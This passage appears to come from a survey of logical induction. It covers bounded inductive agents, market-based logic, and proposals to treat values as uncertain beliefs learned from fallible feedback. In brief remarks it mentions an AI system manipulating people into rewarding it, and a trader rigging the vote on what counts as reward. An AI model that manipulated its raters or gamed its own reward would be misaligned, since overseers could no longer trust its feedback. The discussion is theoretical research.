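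One reader of the post suggested adding traders to keep the market's probability for every action above some minimum. Sam Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't help, because the misleading trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10. He also pointed out that a market would get this particular example right if it respected "and", "or" and "not" every day and priced everything already proved at $1. The problem returns when the agent can't prove in time what its actions lead to and has to rely on patterns it has learned.

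Garrabrant also considered forcing the agent to experiment. Whenever the market prices "the agent takes the $5" below 1 cent, the agent takes the $5, and the same rule applies to the $10. Otherwise it compares expected payoffs. As with the sentence about its own price being below 80 cents, the market can't become confident that the agent will leave the $5 alone. The agent takes the $5 on about one day in a hundred, in a pattern that looks random to efficient traders, and the $10 on the other days.

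Some actions are too dangerous to try on one day in a hundred. An action taken as an experiment can also have different effects from the same action taken on purpose, especially if someone is predicting the agent. Suppose the agent also receives $100 times the market's price for "the agent takes the $5". It would get about $104 a day if it nearly always took the $5, and about $11 if it nearly always took the $10. But the price doesn't depend on what the agent does that day, so in its experiments, taking the $10 always brings in $5 more. The agent learns to take the $10 and misses the larger reward. For a similar reason, it learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a program that tries to imitate it.

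The other obstacle in the title arises when the agent has information that a predictor lacks. Suppose the agent sees the result of a coin toss. On heads, it gets an extra $100 times the predictor's probability that it would take the $5 on tails. The best policy is to take the $10 on heads and the $5 on tails, which earns $110 on heads and $5 on tails, an average of $57.50. But once the agent sees heads, it can no longer affect what it would have done on tails, and if it sees tails, the prediction earns it nothing. It therefore takes the $10 both times and averages a little over $10. Poker players face this problem because what a bet reveals depends on how the player would have bet with other cards.

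A Bayesian agent can solve the problem by choosing a policy based on the beliefs it had before seeing the coin. A logical inductor that has learned something by calculating has no such fixed starting beliefs to return to. According to Garrabrant, universal inductors were an attempt to supply them, but they don't work for this purpose.

### What if the agent did something impossible?

If the agent is a program, arithmetic determines what it does. Suppose it takes the $5. Then "the agent takes the $10" contradicts PA, so PA proves both "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" and "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing". The agent needs to believe the first and not the second, but ordinary logic doesn't distinguish them. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible first half a *counterpossible*.

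In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen tried to have a market learn from experience to predict counterfactuals correctly. Each agent in a series chooses one action after working out what earlier agents did and what various traders had predicted.

Demski argues in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent's expectations about what would happen if it acted should equal its conditional expectations, because otherwise a bookie can offer it bets that guarantee it a loss. Demski concedes that agents who reason this way do silly things in a problem called Troll Bridge, where a troll will blow up a bridge if and only if the agent crosses it because the agent's axioms are inconsistent. Suppose the agent's axioms are those of Peano arithmetic (PA), and PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion. An agent that acts on its proofs would then cross only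 if PA also proved something contradictory, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if it is provable that crossing leads to an explosion, then crossing leads to an explosion". By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion, and the agent never crosses, even though the bridge is safe.

### Hypotheses that bid for the right to choose

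Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid counterpossibles by assigning no payoff to options the agent doesn't take. In each round t, the agent sees a finite list of options, picks one, announces an estimate eₜ of its reward, and receives the actual reward rₜ, which is between $0 and $1. Its objective covers only the current round.

The agent learns from *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward hₜ. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

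- *No overestimation.* In the long run, its estimates are not higher than its rewards on average. The average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds may stay below zero, but it can't keep returning to any fixed amount above zero.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. There must be a set of test rounds, in which the agent chose what the hypothesis recommended, such that the sum of rₜ − hₜ over the tests so far falls toward minus infinity as the rejections continue.

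A choice about π shows how the conditions work together. In round t, one option pays $1 if the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π is a 1, and nothing otherwise. The other pays a known sum xₜ. One hypothesis is "take xₜ and expect xₜ". Taking xₜ always pays exactly what this hypothesis predicts, so tests can never count against it, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least xₜ.

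Another hypothesis is "bet on the digit and expect 49 cents". If the agent can't predict the digits, the tests pay 50 cents on average, so the hypothesis gains a cent per test. The agent can reject it only finitely often too, and the same is true for 49.9 cents and so on. The agent's estimate therefore ends up at or above roughly the larger of xₜ and 50 cents. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn that much on average, which requires nearly always choosing the better option.

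The theory also handles a case that a logically omniscient agent cannot. One option pays 50 cents. The other pays $1 if the agent chooses the first option, and nothing otherwise. If an omniscient agent knew it would take the 50 cents, it would expect the other option to pay $1 and switch, which contradicts what it knew. A BRIA gets nothing whenever it tries the second option, so it learns to take the 50 cents in all but a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero.

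Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs exist by constructing an agent that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises or its whole balance, whichever is lower. The agent takes the option the highest bidder recommends and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Suppose a hypothesis with 90 cents wins by promising 90 cents for an option that pays 30. It pays 90 cents, gets 30 back, and can bid only about 30 cents in the next round. A hypothesis that has 50 cents, promises 50 and delivers 50 can keep bidding 50 forever.

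Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) dollars for hypothesis number i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up without limit over the rounds, so even one with a bad record eventually gets another chance. But the combined allowance of all hypotheses in a single round shrinks toward zero. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance paid out so far, which is less than $24 after a million rounds, or about 0.002 cents a round. Coverage follows from the same accounts. A hypothesis that promises more than the agent's estimate must have less than $1 left, and since its total allowance grows without limit, its losses in tests must too.

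The auction costs little more than running the hypotheses. If each takes on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs g(t) times a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. It can't do without that factor. If an agent were as fast as the hypotheses it covers, one hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise $1. It would outbid the agent again and again, and the agent could never test it. (The argument assumes that the agent has at least two options and an estimate below $1 in infinitely many rounds.)

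If an efficient program can find an option and calculate its guaranteed payoff, BRIAs learn to earn at least that much on average. This protects them in the long run from schemes that extract money. They also earn at least the average payoff of an option whose payoffs look random to them.

Two BRIAs can learn to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 70 cents, mutual defection pays each 30, and a player who defects alone gets $1 while the other gets nothing. Both agents estimate a reward of 50 cents and cooperate in most rounds. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 90 cents outbids them, but they test it only in rounds when the other player defects too. Each test pays 30 cents, so the agents never come to trust the hypothesis. The criterion permits this cooperation but doesn't require it, and it also permits a pair that cooperates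 in only about 5% of rounds. It guarantees each player only the 30 cents that player could secure with a fixed choice.

The promises are essential to the theory. Suppose an agent choosing among sums of money followed whichever rule had earned more in tests. If it tested "take the largest sum" mainly when all the sums were small, and a worse rule mainly when they were large, the worse rule would look better. When rules make promises, "take the largest sum" can promise exactly that sum each time and always deliver it.

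Researchers who study learning to choose usually judge an agent by its *regret*, the gap between what it earned and what the best option would have paid. Oesterheld and colleagues give a case in which an agent with less regret earns less. Option A pays 25 cents plus 50 cents times the probability that the agent chooses A. Option B pays what A pays, plus 25 cents times the same probability. An agent that always takes A earns 75 cents and has a regret of 25 cents, because B would have paid $1. An agent that always takes B has no regret but earns only 25 cents. A BRIA that doesn't randomise learns to take A, because A pays 75 cents each time the BRIA chooses it.

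Unlike a logical inductor, a BRIA isn't required to have coherent beliefs even in the limit, and it is an open question whether a modified criterion could add this requirement. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that logical inductors with pseudorandom experiments could be used to build BRIAs, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require agents to randomise. BRIAs still have to experiment, because a hypothesis that promises $1 for a harmful option will outbid any agent with lower estimates. The agent must therefore try that option infinitely often, though the share of rounds in which it does so can tend to zero. The theory limits the harm by assuming that rewards are never negative.

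### Running the algorithm

LIA is still far too slow for practical use. Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python*, written to accompany a guide for software engineers, is a small package that carries out the algorithm's steps. The author put simplicity before efficiency. The user supplies a trading algorithm with each observation, so the package doesn't have to work through a list of all efficient programs.

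The package includes an example with two updates. The first gives "the sky is blue" a probability of 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" a probability of 0. The second swaps these probabilities. The criterion allows this because it doesn't restrict the prices on any finite number of days, so the result isn't a programming error. But it does show that a short run of a logical inductor is of little use.

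Even this version soon becomes infeasible to run as the number of sentences grows, because it keeps LIA's exhaustive searches. The trading formulas also grow exponentially with that number, because Budgeter inserts copies of a trader's original formula into the new one.

The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that logical induction sets no upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no effective estimates of how much computing a task will take. A theory that did both would let researchers skip machine-learning experiments whose results it predicted, but a faster program would not by itself make logical induction predictive in this way.

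### Learning one feature of a complicated world

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, adapted the market to forecast an endless sequence of observations. Many forecasting methods assume that one of the forecaster's hypotheses describes the world completely, which requires the world to be simpler than the forecaster. Methods that assume nothing about the world usually have guarantees only for short-term forecasts. Kosoy sought a method between these two, for a world that may be very complicated but has some simple features the forecaster can learn.

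Suppose every second bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, and the other bits follow no pattern. A forecaster should learn to predict the repeats even though it can't predict the rest. Kosoy represents such knowledge with an *incomplete model*, a set of probability distributions that contains every weighted average of its members. Here the set contains all distributions in which the repeats are certain. Another incomplete model describes a sensor with three possible readings that gives a random one 30% of the time, so each reading has a probability of at least 10% whatever the sensor is observing.

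Kosoy proved that for any list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge with probability 1 to every model on the list that is true of the source. The proof requires a mild condition on how the models behave as observations come in. The convergence holds even if an adversary chooses the unpredictable part after seeing the forecasts.

The forecaster sets its probabilities as MarketMaker sets prices, so that a collection of gamblers can't make a net profit. Each model has gamblers who bet whenever the forecast falls outside it. For example, if the forecast gives one of the sensor's readings a probability of 4%, a gambler can buy a share of that reading for 4 cents. If the model is true, the share is worth at least 10 cents on average, so the gambler would gain without limit if the forecaster kept making such mistakes.

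These forecasts are complete probability distributions, so they are coherent from the start, unlike the prices in LIA. But Kosoy leaves computing time out of the analysis, and the observations are ordinary events instead of proofs. The theory therefore extends the market method but does not address logical omniscience.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) addresses the problem of the repeated bits with a weighted mixture of hypotheses instead of a market. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 that the universal semimeasure M can fail to learn the repeats. They used M's own predictions to choose the free bits so that M kept giving some repeats a probability clearly below 1.

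Kusum's predictor mixes the probabilities of all machines that can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that consult it. These machines can look up the mixture's forecasts, and one of them copies those forecasts except at the repeats, which it predicts with certainty. Because the mixture dominates every hypothesis it contains, its total loss can exceed this machine's by only a limited amount, so its forecasts for the repeats must approach certainty.

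The result covers any computable rule that confines the probability of the next bit to an interval. Let dₜ be the distance between the forecast and the interval at step t. If the rule is true of the source, then the expected value E satisfies

2 · E[d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …] ≤ (K + C) · ln 2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. If K + C were 100, for example, the expected number of forecasts more than ten percentage points outside the interval would be below 3,500. This is a limit on the total error, whereas Kosoy's theorem guarantees only convergence.

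The predictor gives probabilities to bits rather than mathematical sentences, and programs can at best approximate its oracle in the limit, so it is not a logical inductor. Its closest connection to logical induction is a theorem about bias. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's weighted average error keeps returning to zero, and that it converges to zero if feedback is timely. In Kusum's setting, each bit arrives before the next forecast, and the average error converges to zero for every computable weighting based on the forecasts, as long as the total weight grows without limit. The proof turns a bet that would profit from a bias into a hypothesis inside the mixture. Dominance then limits what the bet can win, much as LIA limits a trader's winnings.

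### Reading a logic off a market

In the 2016 market, exactly one of φ and not-φ is true in every plausible world from the first day, so traders can force the two prices toward a total of $1. An earlier draft achieved this with a rule that let traders exchange a share of φ and a share of not-φ for a dollar. At prices of 50 and 45 cents, a trader could buy one share of each for 95 cents and make a 5-cent profit on the exchange. Both designs assume classical logic from the start. Demski therefore holds that logical induction gives no independent reason to think that rational beliefs should approximate classical logic or classical probability.

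Eisenstat has worked out an unpublished version of logical induction for intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every sentence is either true or false. In this version, the prices of φ and not-φ need not add up to a dollar. Conditioning on "φ or not-φ" brings back classical probabilities.

In two posts from late 2025, Demski asked which logic a market would produce if nobody chose one in advance. The setting resembles Brian Skyrms's work on radical probabilism, in which beliefs can change rationally without anything becoming certain. The market trades goods, which can be anything with a price between $0 and $1 and need not be propositions. These goods never have to pay out. Traders grow richer by predicting how prices will change, and the market values their holdings at current prices instead of by what they would be worth in plausible worlds.

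The logic comes from trades that can never lose money. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow is worth at least as much as one that pays $1 only if it rains tomorrow after a cloudy morning, so the market maker can give up the cloudy-morning ticket for the rain ticket without risk. In general, good A implies good B if giving up A to get B can never lose money, just as "it rains after a cloudy morning" implies "it rains".

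A dollar then represents "true", because no good is ever worth more, and a contract that pays nothing represents "false". Negation corresponds to *shorting*, which means selling a good one doesn't own. A trader who shorts a share of G must set aside $1 to cover the highest price G could reach, so the position is worth $1 minus the price of G. Shorting the short gives $1 − ($1 − G), which is G again. "Not not G" is therefore equivalent to G, as in classical logic but not in intuitionistic logic.

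*Market Logic II* defines two versions of "and" and two of "or", each as a contract whose payoff depends on the prices of G and H. The table shows what each contract is worth when G costs 30 cents and its negation therefore costs 70.

| Contract | Payoff | G with not-G | G with G |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "or" | the more valuable good | 70 cents | 30 cents |
| First "and" | the less valuable good | 30 cents | 30 cents |
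| Second "or" | the sum of the prices, up to $1 | $1 | 60 cents |
| Second "and" | the sum of the prices minus $1, but at least $0 | $0 | $0 |

With the first "or", "G or not G" is worth a dollar only if G costs $0 or $1. With the second, it is worth a dollar whatever G costs, but "G or G" is no longer the same as G. Classical logic has both properties, but this market has both only for goods priced at $0 or $1.

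Outside evidence also becomes optional. One can model a proof or an observation by telling the market maker to fix the price of a good forever, but a sufficiently wealthy trader could also hold the price fixed by trading against anyone who moved it. Demski therefore treats outside evidence as a way of representing an arbitrarily wealthy trader.

*Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* uses a similar trader within the 2016 framework. Given any prices that the existing traders can't exploit, it adds one trader whose orders are always the exact opposite of everyone else's combined. The orders then balance at those prices, so the enlarged market reproduces them. The new trader loses whatever the others gain, so it can keep trading forever if their gains are limited, but it would go broke if they could exploit the prices.

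Demski calls the market logic sketch unfinished. It doesn't define a computable market, and Demski believes but has not proved that the four operations are enough to approximate every contract of the kind considered. The sketch also assumes the limits of $0 and $1 rather than deriving them. Someone who thinks that every meaningful statement is true or false may see no use for the result. Demski tentatively answers that it describes reasoning with vague ideas that nobody has yet made precise. To support that reading, Demski would like to know when such a market starts to treat its goods according to classical logic.

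## Proposals since 2020 to treat values as uncertain beliefs

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, separates an agent's beliefs from its values. The beliefs are probabilities for how the world might be, and the values are a *utility function*, which gives every complete possible world a number for how good it is. The agent rates an action by averaging these numbers, weighted by the probability of each world if it takes the action. Evidence changes the probabilities but not the utility function, which the agent is assumed to know and be able to compute.

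People don't seem to have such a function at hand. They are often unsure how much they care about something, and may change their minds after a week's thought without new evidence. A logical inductor also changes its prices through further computation, so Abram Demski and others have suggested using one to estimate values. On this view, "it would be good to take the job" gets an estimate that further thought can improve, much like the price of a claim about a distant digit of π.

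In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski argues against *reductive utility*, Demski's term for the view that a possible world is a complete physical description of the universe, that utility is a function of such worlds, and that a program can compute this function. On this view, if the universe consists of quarks and someone values beauty, their utility function has to contain a beauty detector that works on quarks. The view also implies that once the physical description is complete, there can be no further uncertainty about what is good.

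The assumption about programs also excludes some simple preferences. Suppose an agent gains 10 points of utility if it ever presses a button and loses 10 if it never does. A program could read a daily record such as 0001000…, with a 1 for the day of the press, and print 10 when it reaches the 1. But if the record is all zeros, the program can never safely print −10, because the next digit might be a 1, so no program can compute this utility function.

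### Values for events instead of worlds

Demski's alternative starts from a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, both probability and value belong to *events*, such as "I get the job", and nothing requires complete worlds to exist. An agent can always describe an event in more detail, and the axioms in fact assume that no description is ever complete. If X and Y can't both happen, their values must satisfy

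V(X or Y) = (P(X)·V(X) + P(Y)·V(Y)) / (P(X) + P(Y)).

For example, suppose someone has a 10% chance of a job in Lyon, which they value at 0.9, and a 30% chance of a job in Turin, which they value at 0.5. They must then value getting one of the two jobs at (0.09 + 0.15)/0.4 = 0.6. Expected utility theory uses the same equation, but it derives all three values from the utilities of worlds. Here the agent estimates the values directly and only has to keep them consistent.

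The button is now easier to handle, because the agent can calculate the value of its situation without ever evaluating an infinite record. If the agent gives a probability of q to ever pressing the button, that value is 20q − 10. Suppose q starts at 1/2 and half of the remaining chance of a press falls on each new day. After one, two and three days without a press, q is 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9, so the value falls from 0 to about −3.3, −6 and −7.8. The agent would press the button at once, since pressing it is worth 10.

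Demski's preferred version replaces the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms with logical induction. Utility becomes a logically uncertain variable, and the agent may revise its expectations in any way that traders can't easily exploit. In a discussion of the post, Demski suggested that the market could include shares that pay out the utility, and use conditional bets to value events.

A contract that pays the utility in dollars if X happens, and nothing otherwise, should cost P(X)·V(X). For the two jobs, these contracts should cost 9 and 15 cents, and the contract for "Lyon or Turin" should cost 24. If it costs 28, a trader can sell it, buy the other two, and keep 4 cents, whatever the utility turns out to be.

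The utility shares might never pay out. Demski compares such shares to collector's items, which have a market price even though nobody can redeem them. Traders would still push the prices to be consistent with one another and over time. If outside information arrives, such as a verdict on one hypothetical case, their trades can spread its effects to other cases. What the market values at the start depends on how much money each trader has.

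Such an agent can still make a disastrous mistake with the button. If waiting has a real benefit, the agent may wait every day because it expects to press the button later, and so never press it. No finite record can refute "I will press it eventually", just as no finite search can rule out a proof of non-standard length. Demski accepts that this behaviour is coherent. He adds that the people who built such a system might well object, and that the system would then need a way to learn from their objection.

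### Changing one's mind without becoming certain of anything

A theory in which values shift through reflection must explain how they can change rationally without new facts. Jeffrey had an account of such change, which he called *radical probabilism*. Updating by Bayes' theorem requires a reasoner to become certain of some proposition E, but Jeffrey pointed out that experience often provides no such proposition. Someone who sees a piece of cloth by candlelight may go from 30% to 70% confident that it is green, without being able to state what they saw that justified exactly this change.

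Jeffrey's rule for such cases averages over the possibilities. If a shop will buy the cloth with a probability of 40% if it is green and 80% if it isn't, the chance of a sale is now

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52,

down from 0.68. The rule assumes *rigidity*, meaning that the glimpse changed the probability of green but not the two conditional probabilities. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* explains that Jeffrey did not think rigidity always holds, and that he also denied that there is an ideal, unbiased starting point for learning.

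Demski's post *Radical Probabilism* (2020) examines which assumptions make Bayesian updating required. If an observation makes E certain and leaves probabilities conditional on E unchanged, the new probability of any A must equal the old probability of A given E. If beliefs also change only through observation, every change must be a Bayesian update of this kind. A radical probabilist rejects these assumptions but still obeys the laws of probability at any one time. Logical induction is even more permissive, because its daily prices obey those laws only approximately.

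Without some restriction to replace the ones Jeffrey dropped, any change of mind would count as rational. The philosopher Brian Skyrms supplied one in work from 1987 on, by asking which changes let a bookie make a sure profit over time. A reasoner avoids this loss only if today's probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. Skyrms argued in 1996 that this condition is enough to make beliefs converge in the long run. Logical inductors satisfy an approximate version of it, and Demski said in a 2020 talk that radical probabilism and logical induction offer more or less the same insight.

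The condition restricts how opinions change, but not which opinions an agent starts with. Huttegger (2017), in a book chapter that shares the title *Radical Probabilism* with Demski's post, treats consistency over time as one of two main aspects of Bayesian learning. The other is symmetry, which includes judgements that the order of a series of coin tosses doesn't matter, for example. A theory of values needs some counterpart to these symmetry judgements, because an agent with terrible values could revise them in a perfectly consistent way.

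Defenders of Bayesian updating reply that one can always suppose the person in candlelight became certain of some unstated proposition about their visual experience and updated on it. Demski does not object to such propositions, but thinks it is often easier, and closer to conscious experience, to do without them.

### When the feedback may be wrong too

In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Demski applied this attitude to how an AI system should learn what people want. *Normativity* here means correct behaviour, in the loose sense of what one "should" do. Demski's main example is language. There are right and wrong ways to use English, but no authority has a complete list of the rules, and even fluent speakers make mistakes. A child therefore can't learn correct English by copying everything adults say, and has to work out which examples to discount. Adults' corrections are fallible too.

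In the same post, Demski asks for systems that can treat any feedback as uncertain, including feedback about how to interpret feedback. The follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, starts from the problem that nobody can write down a perfect measure of success for an AI system to optimise. The usual response is to make the system uncertain about human values and let it learn them. But its learning rule may be flawed too, in which case the same problem recurs in the choice of that rule.

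Suppose a system assumes that each rater is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. If ten raters approve of an answer, the system multiplies the odds that the answer is good by 4¹⁰, or about a million. If nine of them copied the first, it should have multiplied the odds by only 4. More copied approvals will only make the system more confident. To correct the error, it must be able to learn that its assumption about raters is wrong, and the source it learns this from might also be mistaken. Demski later gave a similar argument about training by reward. Reward alone can't distinguish a system that does what people want from one that manipulates people into rewarding it.

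Markets suit this problem because they don't need a strict division between evidence and opinion. Demski developed the point in a later post on what he calls *judgements*. An order to buy is a prediction that the price will rise, but it also moves the price, so it works as evidence for everyone else. A Bayesian update is the special case of a buyer who holds a share forever. Most strategies mix prediction and evidence. A trader who buys below 3 cents and sells above 5, for instance, predicts a range and also pushes the price toward it.

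Some traders in such a market trade for profit, while others spend money to make prices reflect what they have observed. A trader of the latter kind could fix a price permanently only if it were arbitrarily wealthy. A person's judgment that an answer was helpful could instead be represented by a trader with limited funds, which other traders could outbid if they had evidence that the person was careless. This would allow every level of feedback to be corrected, but it leaves undecided how much money each source of feedback should start with.

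### Agents made of parts

Richard Ngo has proposed a theory of *coalitional agency* in which an agent consists of parts with their own beliefs and goals. In a 2025 version, the parts predict observations by trading in a market like a logical inductor, and they bid for the right to carry out plans in auctions like those of the BRIA theory. But they settle the agent's values by voting. Ngo argues that a prediction market doesn't help with values because nothing shows which value was right in the way that an observation can show which prediction was right.

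Demski disagrees, and thinks that a market can usefully price values without outside feedback. Traders can correct the 28-cent contract in the job example, which a vote might not do. But if two parts simply disagree about whether Lyon is better than Turin, prices can be consistent with either city ranked higher, and the outcome depends on which part has more money. Ngo's voting rule makes this explicit by giving each part's favourite option a probability of winning equal to that part's share of the votes. Parts with different favourites then have a reason to agree on a compromise.

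Ngo also considers the simpler idea of giving the group one utility function, a weighted average of the parts' utility functions. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cakes in proportion to how many they get. If Alice's weight is 60% and Bob's is 40%, Alice gets every cake. With equal weights, the group is indifferent to who gets them. One critic replied that Alice should welcome a deal that gives her all the cakes in half of all cases, as long as the group then makes more than twice as many. Ngo accepted this but pointed out that whoever loses has a strong incentive to break the deal, and both have an incentive to lie beforehand about how hard it is to make cakes for them.

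A part that controls the agent's values could also rig them. In an earlier toy model by Ngo, traders earn money by predicting observations and taking rewarded actions, and spend some of it on votes about what counts as reward. A reader objected that a rich trader could vote to reward something very easy and then collect the reward forever. Ngo answered that other traders would bid for the same easy actions and drive up their price, so the rich trader would have to reward something that only it could do. The reader was not convinced that this would be hard. Ngo still considers the risk realistic, because people join cults and then look for evidence that the cult is right.

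*Agents as webs of beliefs* treats goals as influences on beliefs. It uses logical inductors to model beliefs that are consistent with related beliefs but not all consistent with each other. It can also describe self-fulfilling beliefs. For example, if someone's arm moves whenever they fully expect it to, the expectation works as an action.

In the post's example, a runner has a 36% chance of winning a race after training and a 4% chance otherwise. The runner thinks they have a 25% chance of training, so their chance of winning is 12%. Active inference, a theory of the brain, offers one way to represent the goal of winning, which is to set the probability of winning artificially high. If the runner sets it to 28%, the chance of training has to rise to 75% to match.

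This has two faults. If winning is all that matters, the runner should be certain to train, but the 75% depends only on the number chosen. If the runner instead sets the probability of winning to 50%, no amount of training can make it consistent, so they would have to believe something false about the race. The post therefore replaces the fixed probability with a gentle upward pull. Evidence keeps the 36% and the 4% fixed, but the belief about training can rise to nearly 100% because it makes itself true. A fully rational agent is the limiting case in which the pull is vanishingly weak compared with the evidence. The idea has no rigorous formulation yet, and such an agent might settle on a mediocre set of self-fulfilling beliefs when a better one exists.

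A critic of Demski's has questioned whether a logical inductor can represent desires. If a machine does whatever the market predicts it will do, then "I will stand up" and "I will stay seated" would each come true if the market predicted it. Accuracy therefore can't decide between them, and the critic would locate the desires in whatever does. Demski replied that a standard program that learns to solve mazes also uses only statistical estimates of future reward, and these still guide it to the cheese. Both agree that an agent needs some way to select among self-fulfilling predictions.

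### The case for keeping the utility function

Vanessa Kosoy, whose forecasting method uses incomplete models of the world, defended utility functions in a review of *An Orthodox Case*. Kosoy agrees that an agent shouldn't have to define its values in terms of quarks, but argues that the agent could define utility over people, or whatever else it cares about, and then learn physics as a more detailed account of how those things behave. Kosoy's theory along these lines keeps the utility function but replaces ordinary averages with more cautious ones and restricts which preferences an agent can have.

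Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and showed that Demski's treatment of the button depends on a convenient choice of probabilities. Suppose coin tosses pick a random program at the start, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps. A computer can simulate any number of days. But the probability that the button *ever* goes down is the probability that a random program halts. This is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. In this case, estimating values for events directly is no easier than computing the utility of worlds.

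Another reader argued that the button example needs only two possible worlds, "pressed at some time" and "never pressed". The utility function would then be a table with two entries, and the only difficulty would be in the probabilities, which logical induction can handle. Demski answered that the table stops working once the agent also cares a little about how good each day is, and that an agent observes single days rather than all of time.

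Demski has since conceded that the post set up a false choice for illustration, and that it shows only that there is an alternative to one particular view, which may be more useful. Anyone with ordinary probabilities and a utility function can convert them to the Jeffrey–Bolker form by assigning each event its expected utility. Demski believes that some computable values for events correspond to no computable utility function, but has not proved this in detail.

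Demski and Kosoy still disagree about whether thinking about values ever finishes. Demski gives the example of someone drawn to the outlooks of both classical economics and hippies. The two outlooks are about mostly different things, so averaging them makes little sense, and reconciling them takes philosophical work that may never end. Demski compares this to a logical inductor, which never arrives at a finished set of probabilities. Kosoy answers that we should not expect any mathematical principle of rationality to reconcile economists with hippies. In Kosoy's view, people are only partly coherent, their preferences change, and how those preferences change is another fact for an AI system to learn.

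### Values that change instead of improving

If Kosoy is right about people, calling a change of values "learning" may be a mistake. The essay *We don't know our own values but reward bridges the is-ought* argues instead that people are uncertain about their values and that feelings of reward give them evidence about them. A commenter objected that people can learn about something only if there is a fact about it for their beliefs to approach. The commenter accepted that desires shift as people think, but saw no reason to expect them to converge on anything that deserves to be called "our values".

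Predictable changes in values are the hardest for the belief view to explain. *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* describes someone who is glad at 20 to get a job with a lot of travel, but at 40 would much rather travel only occasionally. People often know in advance that they will change like this. If both attitudes were estimates of one fixed quantity, a 20-year-old who expects the change should, by Skyrms's condition, already share the 40-year-old's opinion. That seems wrong, since it isn't irrational to enjoy travel while young. In a 2020 book, Pettigrew proposes choosing by a weighted average of what one's past, present and future selves value, without treating any of them as better informed.

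Someone who thinks of values as beliefs can reply that "travel is good for me at 20" and "travel is good for me at 40" are different claims, and that the traveller may believe the first and doubt the second at every age. This reply removes the inconsistency but makes the view harder to test. Attaching a date can turn almost any change of heart into a new claim, so requiring consistency over time then rules out little.

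## Which guarantees hold for beliefs about values

Suppose someone promises to help a friend move house on Saturday and is then offered $300 to work that day. Let V be the sentence "keeping this promise matters more than the benefit of breaking it". In a market that prices V, traders can represent the different considerations. Garrabrant and colleagues proved their theorems for sentences about anything, as long as a program can list the axioms. They don't discuss values, so we have to work out what the theorems imply about V from the conditions the theorems require.

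### Five days of prices for a promise

Three traders are enough to show how such a market works. The promise trader represents the importance of keeping one's word, and orders 0.7 − v shares of V when V costs v dollars. The money trader represents the $300 and trades only not-V, ordering 0.5 − w shares when not-V costs w dollars. The consistency trader represents neither, and sells c·(v + w − 1) shares of each sentence, where c is 2 on day 3 and doubles each day after. The table gives the prices at which all orders balance.

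| Day | New trader | Price of V | Price of not-V | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Promise trader | 70.0 cents | 0 cents | 70.0 cents |
| 2 | Money trader | 70.0 cents | 50.0 cents | 120.0 cents |
| 3 | Consistency trader | 62.0 cents | 42.0 cents | 104.0 cents |
| 4 | None | 61.1 cents | 41.1 cents | 102.2 cents |
| 5 | None | 60.6 cents | 40.6 cents | 101.2 cents |

On day 1, not-V costs nothing because nobody trades it yet. By day 2, each consideration has pushed up the price of its own sentence, and the two prices add up to $1.20. Anyone who sold one share of each would owe $1 and keep 20 cents, whether or not the promise matters more. On day 3, the consistency trader makes this trade on a small scale, selling 0.08 of a share of each sentence to the other two traders. It receives 8.32 cents and owes 8, and its orders push the prices toward 60 and 40 cents.

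Ordinary facts also affect the price of V. Let U be "the friend has nobody else to help", and suppose that U costs 50 cents, "V and U" costs 45 and "V and not U" costs 15. The price of V is then 90 cents conditional on U and 30 cents conditional on not U. On Friday the friend writes that a cousin is coming to help. If the market conditions on U being false, the price of V falls from 60 to 30 cents. Some of the uncertainty about V was uncertainty about the friend's situation, which a message could remove without settling how much promises matter in general.

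### When a proof or a verdict settles V

The theory can prove V if it contains axioms about values. With the axiom "a promise to a friend outweighs any gain below $500", for example, V is a theorem and its price goes to $1. The market's prices then come to reflect what follows from the axiom, but they don't test the axiom itself.

The other way to settle V is by feedback. The person thinks it over and gives a verdict, and the deductive process releases V or not-V as if someone had proved it. The 2016 framework allows basic sentences that aren't about mathematics, but it requires a program to produce the releases. Garrabrant and colleagues note in a footnote that this rules out adding the results of coin tosses as axioms. They say a logical inductor could be built to take in a random bit every day, but they don't develop the idea.

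A person's verdicts raise the same problem, unless we assume that some program could generate them. LIA could still run on a stream of verdicts, because it needs only the list released so far, and the limits on traders' winnings don't depend on the list's source. But some other theorems rely on traders that run the deductive process themselves to find out when a share has become safe, and those traders would need another way to get the verdicts.

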